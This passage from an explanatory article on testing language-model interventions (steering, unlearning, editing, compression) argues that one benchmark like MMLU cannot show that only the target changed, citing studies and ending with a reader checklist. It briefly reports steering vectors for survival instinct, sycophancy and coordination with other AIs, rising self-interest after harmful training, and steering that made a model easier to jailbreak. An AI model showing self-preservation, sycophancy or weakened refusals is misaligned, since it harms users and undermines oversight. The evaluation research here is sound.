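- **Cover the settings people use.** After training in which three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's self-interest score fell by only 1 point when it reasoned before answering, but by 30 points with reasoning switched off.

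If a simple count can measure the difference, the test needs no scoring model. After comparing two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Kempf and colleagues searched the replies for table formatting and confirmed that the newer version used more tables. The share of replies with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

Such a count could measure the edited Llama model's drift towards Albania. The developer could write 300 new sentence openings about people who have no connection with the region, have the original and edited models finish them, and search the results for Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. Reading some of the results would show whether the search misses cases or counts legitimate mentions. The developer should then repeat the test on a model with ten different edits, also searching for the places named in those edits. If the new places turn up instead, the edited facts are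 the likely cause, and the developer should test future edits by searching for the places they name.

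## Judging a claim that only the target changed

Papers about targeted interventions often conclude that the method "preserves general capabilities". That can mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What one benchmark can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model is not broadly broken. | A broad test on which the original model scores well above chance, and a look at some written replies | Support the claim |
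| This benchmark changed by less than a stated margin. | A margin chosen before testing, paired answers and enough questions | Support the claim, for that benchmark only |
| Only the target changed. | Tests of neighbouring and unrelated abilities, the same neighbours under harder conditions, and a search for changes nobody expected | Disprove the claim, but not establish it |

One broad benchmark can show that a model has not collapsed, because a collapsed model fails at almost everything. Reading some of its replies can catch the exceptions, such as the Zephyr model that scored fairly well on MMLU after unlearning but could barely hold a conversation.

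The claim that only the target changed covers every other ability and behaviour, including those no test exists for, so passing tests cannot prove it. A single counterexample disproves it, such as the drift towards Albania that Pope and colleagues found after ten ROME edits. A developer can instead report which abilities they tested, how large a change each test could have detected, and how they looked for other changes.

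### How often a benchmark catches narrow damage

Suppose a model's abilities fall into 20 families, such as arithmetic, reading and refusing dangerous requests, and an intervention harms three of them. A benchmark drawn at random has a 3 in 20 chance, or 15%, of testing a harmed family. If the developer draws five benchmarks for five different families, the chance that all of them miss the damage is

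17/20 × 16/19 × 15/18 × 14/17 × 13/16 = 0.40

so they catch it about 60% of the time. To reach 95%, the developer would have to test 12 of the 20 families.

This calculation assumes that the developer chooses at random, each benchmark tests exactly one family, no two test the same one, and each always detects damage to its family. Real tests sometimes miss damage because they have too few questions or are too easy. If each benchmark detected damage only half the time, the chances of finding damage would fall to 7.5% for one benchmark and 34% for five.

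Developers tend to pick convenient tests that are far from the target, rather than choosing at random. But Su and colleagues found that unlearning did the most damage close to the forget set. A check consisting of distant tests will therefore probably detect less damage than the calculation suggests, and one that starts with abilities close to the target should detect more.

Overlap between benchmarks can raise or lower the chance of detecting damage. A benchmark that draws on three families instead of one has a 40% chance of including a harmed one, although its average score may dilute the damage. But if several benchmarks draw on the same families, running all of them adds little.

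Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, estimated how much six benchmarks on a public leaderboard overlap, using the scores of 4,576 models. They separated the differences between models into independent patterns and calculated

effective number of benchmarks = 1 / Σ *λᵢ*²

where *λᵢ* is the share of the variation that pattern *i* explains. If one pattern explained everything, the result would be 1. If six patterns explained equal shares, it would be 6. The result was 1.7. Two of the benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and the reasoning test BBH, ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. The one that added the most independent information was IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

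If five benchmarks overlapped so much that they were only as informative as two, their chance of detecting the damage in the example would fall from 60% to 28%. The figure of 1.7 is only a rough guide, though, because the effective number rose to 4.5 when Sha and Zhao split the same benchmarks into 43 smaller tests and used 188 of the models.

These figures also describe differences between models, and an intervention can separate abilities that normally go together. MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects had an effective number of only 1.1, so models that do well in one subject nearly always do well in the others. Yet RMU reduced Zephyr's virology score to about chance while barely changing its overall MMLU score. So even if two benchmarks rank models similarly, an intervention may lower the score on only one of them.

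### Contrastive Activation Addition's MMLU check

Panickssery and colleagues reported that their steering method "does not significantly affect MMLU performance", apart from some variation. They tested this on 570 two-option questions, measuring the average probability the model assigned to the right answer. Guessing would score 0.50, and Llama 2 13B Chat scored 0.63 without steering.

| Steering vector | Added (strength 1) | Subtracted (strength −1) |
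|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Hallucination | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward now) | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Survival instinct | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Sycophancy | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Refusal | 0.59 | 0.64 |

The results suggest that steering at these strengths did not break the model. Panickssery and colleagues avoided larger strengths because those made the model's writing worse.

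The evidence for a small change on MMLU is weaker. Panickssery and colleagues set no equivalence margin and reported no significance test. Suppose they had scored answers as right or wrong and 14% had flipped, which is the median MMLU flip rate for Singh's compressed models. Under Singh's sample-size formula, 570 questions would be enough to show equivalence only within about ±3.9 points, or about ±4.6 with the correction for ruling out both losses and gains.

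Under the same assumption, some of the losses look real. If each condition used the same questions, the standard error would be about 1.5 points. The 6-point drop from subtracting the hallucination vector would then be nearly four standard errors, and the 5-point drop from subtracting the sycophancy vector would be about three. Both would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 14 comparisons. The model had started only 13 points above chance, so the 6-point drop removed 46% of its above-chance score.

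These calculations are approximate because average probabilities don't vary in the same way as right-or-wrong answers. An average can also fall because the model has become less confident, even if its preferred answers stay the same. The results for individual questions would show whether the preferred answers changed or only the model's confidence in them.

Panickssery and colleagues describe the loss of capability from steering as minimal, which is a weaker claim than that nothing else changed. Their MMLU result does not prove that steering affects only its target. Goyal and Daumé's review of earlier work lists this steering method among those whose developers checked general performance but not neighbouring abilities.

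### The dispute over persona vectors

A *persona vector* is a steering vector for a character trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. The researchers who introduced these vectors in 2025 also proposed using them during fine-tuning, a method they called *preventative steering*. They trained a model on data that would normally teach it a bad trait, while adding the vector for that trait to its activations. Because the vector already supplied the trait, the weights did not have to encode it as strongly to fit the data. They removed the vector before testing the model.

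The researchers reported that steering the model away from a trait caused little or no loss of capability, as measured by MMLU. One reader questioned this because of the results for the evil trait. The reader estimated that steering at strength 1 lowered the evil score from about 90% to 50%, but also lowered MMLU accuracy from about 58% to 50%. On those figures, the model lost about a quarter of its above-chance MMLU score, which is a substantial loss when the trait was only partly suppressed.

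In reply to a separate question about training on harmless data, the researchers described a preliminary experiment in which they fine-tuned a model on correct medical advice while adding the evil vector at strength 3. The model scored 72.3% on MMLU, compared with 68.8% after the same training without steering and 72.4% before fine-tuning. This suggests the method does little harm when the data is harmless. The result doesn't explain the 8-point drop, which came from training on data that taught the model to be evil.

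The same group's *Follow up experiments on preventative steering* provides better evidence about what MMLU can miss. The researchers taught Qwen 2.5 7B 1,000 facts about events after its original training, with 20 phrasings of each. Accuracy on those facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but learning them also made the model hallucinate more. Preventative steering at strength 1.25 brought hallucination back to its original level without lowering MMLU accuracy. But the model then got only 79% of the new facts right, about 140 fewer facts than without steering. MMLU has no questions about those facts, so it couldn't have revealed the loss.

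Steering the finished model against hallucination at runtime reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37% at the strength needed to remove the extra hallucination. Preventative steering was clearly better in this experiment, but it changed more than the target.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged sycophancy or hallucination and applied preventative steering at strengths from 0 to 3. For each model and trait, MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points across all strengths, but the models' answers to harmful requests changed far more. The table shows results for the hallucination vector on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

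| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, strength 0 | Harmful requests that succeeded, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination score stayed at 70% or above in every model, so the vector changed refusal more than it changed its target. This helpful side effect may have mainly reversed damage from the fine-tuning, since training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusal.

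Sycophancy steering had smaller effects on safety, and their direction varied by test. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the success rate on HarmBench was 48% both before and after steering, so an evaluator who ran only HarmBench would have missed that compliance with unsafe requests from another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%.

Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. They also didn't test the evil vector, so the dispute over the 8-point drop remains unresolved. Their results still show that a model's MMLU score can stay nearly constant while its behaviour changes greatly.

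### Singh's audit of published claims

Even a claim about a single benchmark is often impossible for a reader to check. Singh collected 17 published statements that a compressed model matched its original, taken from research papers, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, and software vendors' documents. Singh excluded one because its supposed quotation did not appear in the source. In the remaining 16 cases:

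- Nobody had declared an equivalence margin. Ten of the sources used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number that was always a measured result, never a limit set in advance.
- Nobody had released the question-by-question results for the tasks the claim rested on. Three developers had released such results, but only for other tasks.
- Five claims could not be assessed numerically. Four lacked essential information, such as the number of questions or the original model's score. The other relied on a graded score for image captions, which Singh's method for right-or-wrong answers couldn't handle.

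For the other 11 claims, Singh applied a 2-point margin and estimated churn from similar compressed models. Ten of the evaluations had enough questions. The eleventh had 1,838 and needed an estimated 2,010, so it would have had enough if churn were slightly lower. A test designed to rule out gains as well as losses would need about 39% more questions, so some of the ten might also have too few.

Singh does not call any of the claims false, and 16 sources are too few to show how common these omissions are. A test with enough questions could have shown equivalence, but it may not have. To check whether it did, a reader needs the answers to individual questions. For a few thousand questions, these fit in a file of a few megabytes, so there is little excuse for leaving them out.

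Singh's calculations show why the margin has to be set first. At one stage, Singh used the largest change each source reported as that source's margin, and five evaluations appeared to have too few questions. Singh later withdrew this approach because a measured result isn't a margin. With a 2-point margin for every source, only one evaluation appeared to have too few questions.

### The case for running one broad benchmark

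Running only MMLU is a reasonable way to screen interventions. It takes little compute, and readers can compare the result with those in many other papers as long as the set-up is the same. A researcher with 20 candidate vectors can quickly discard those that severely damage the model and run the slower tests on the rest.

Broad benchmarks are good at detecting this kind of damage. MMLU alone showed the damage from Auto Steer and from SPARE applied to every token.

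*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. If an intervention weakens whatever general ability lies behind that factor, almost any broad test should detect it. The result is also a reason not to treat many similar benchmarks as evidence of wide coverage.

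Critics can also ask for too much. Nobody can test every ability, so requiring researchers to prove that nothing else changed would prevent them from publishing any intervention. It makes sense to match the amount of testing to the stakes. A laboratory demonstration may need only MMLU and a look at the model's replies, while a model that will advise patients needs tests of the advice it will give.

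This defence justifies using a broad benchmark to look for gross damage, but not concluding that the intervention was specific. The argument that more thorough testing takes too many resources is also weaker for a finished intervention than for a list of candidates, since even Pope and colleagues' search for unexpected changes takes fairly few. It also takes no extra testing to write "MMLU accuracy fell by 1 point on 2,000 questions" instead of "general capabilities are preserved".

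### A checklist for readers

A paper that doesn't answer all of these questions well may still be right about its intervention, but readers have less reason to believe it.

| Question | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Does the conclusion go beyond the abilities tested? | MMLU barely moved under preventative steering, while success on harmful requests fell by up to 85 points. |
| Do the detailed results match the summary? | A reader of the persona vectors results pointed to an 8-point MMLU loss behind the words "little or no". |
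| Did the researchers set a margin in advance and use enough questions for it? | Contrastive Activation Addition's 570 questions could certify equivalence only within about 4 points. |
| Can readers see how many answers broke and how many recovered? | One compressed model kept exactly the same accuracy on a geography test although a third of its results had flipped. |
| Did the original model's score leave room for a loss? | Gemma 2 2B scored zero on GSM8K before steering, so its score could not fall. |
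| Did the researchers test the target's closest neighbours? | RMU brought Zephyr's virology score down to chance, but the MMLU average fell by only one point. |
| Did they repeat those tests under harder conditions? | Steering Llama 3.1 8B to refuse less barely affected plain harmful requests, but made the model much easier to jailbreak. |
| Did they test the strength or number of edits that users will get? | Llama 2 7B lost less than two MMLU points after 20 ROME edits and scored almost zero after 100. |
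| Did anyone read the replies? | Ten edits left yes-or-no scores almost unchanged while the model's writing drifted towards Albania. |
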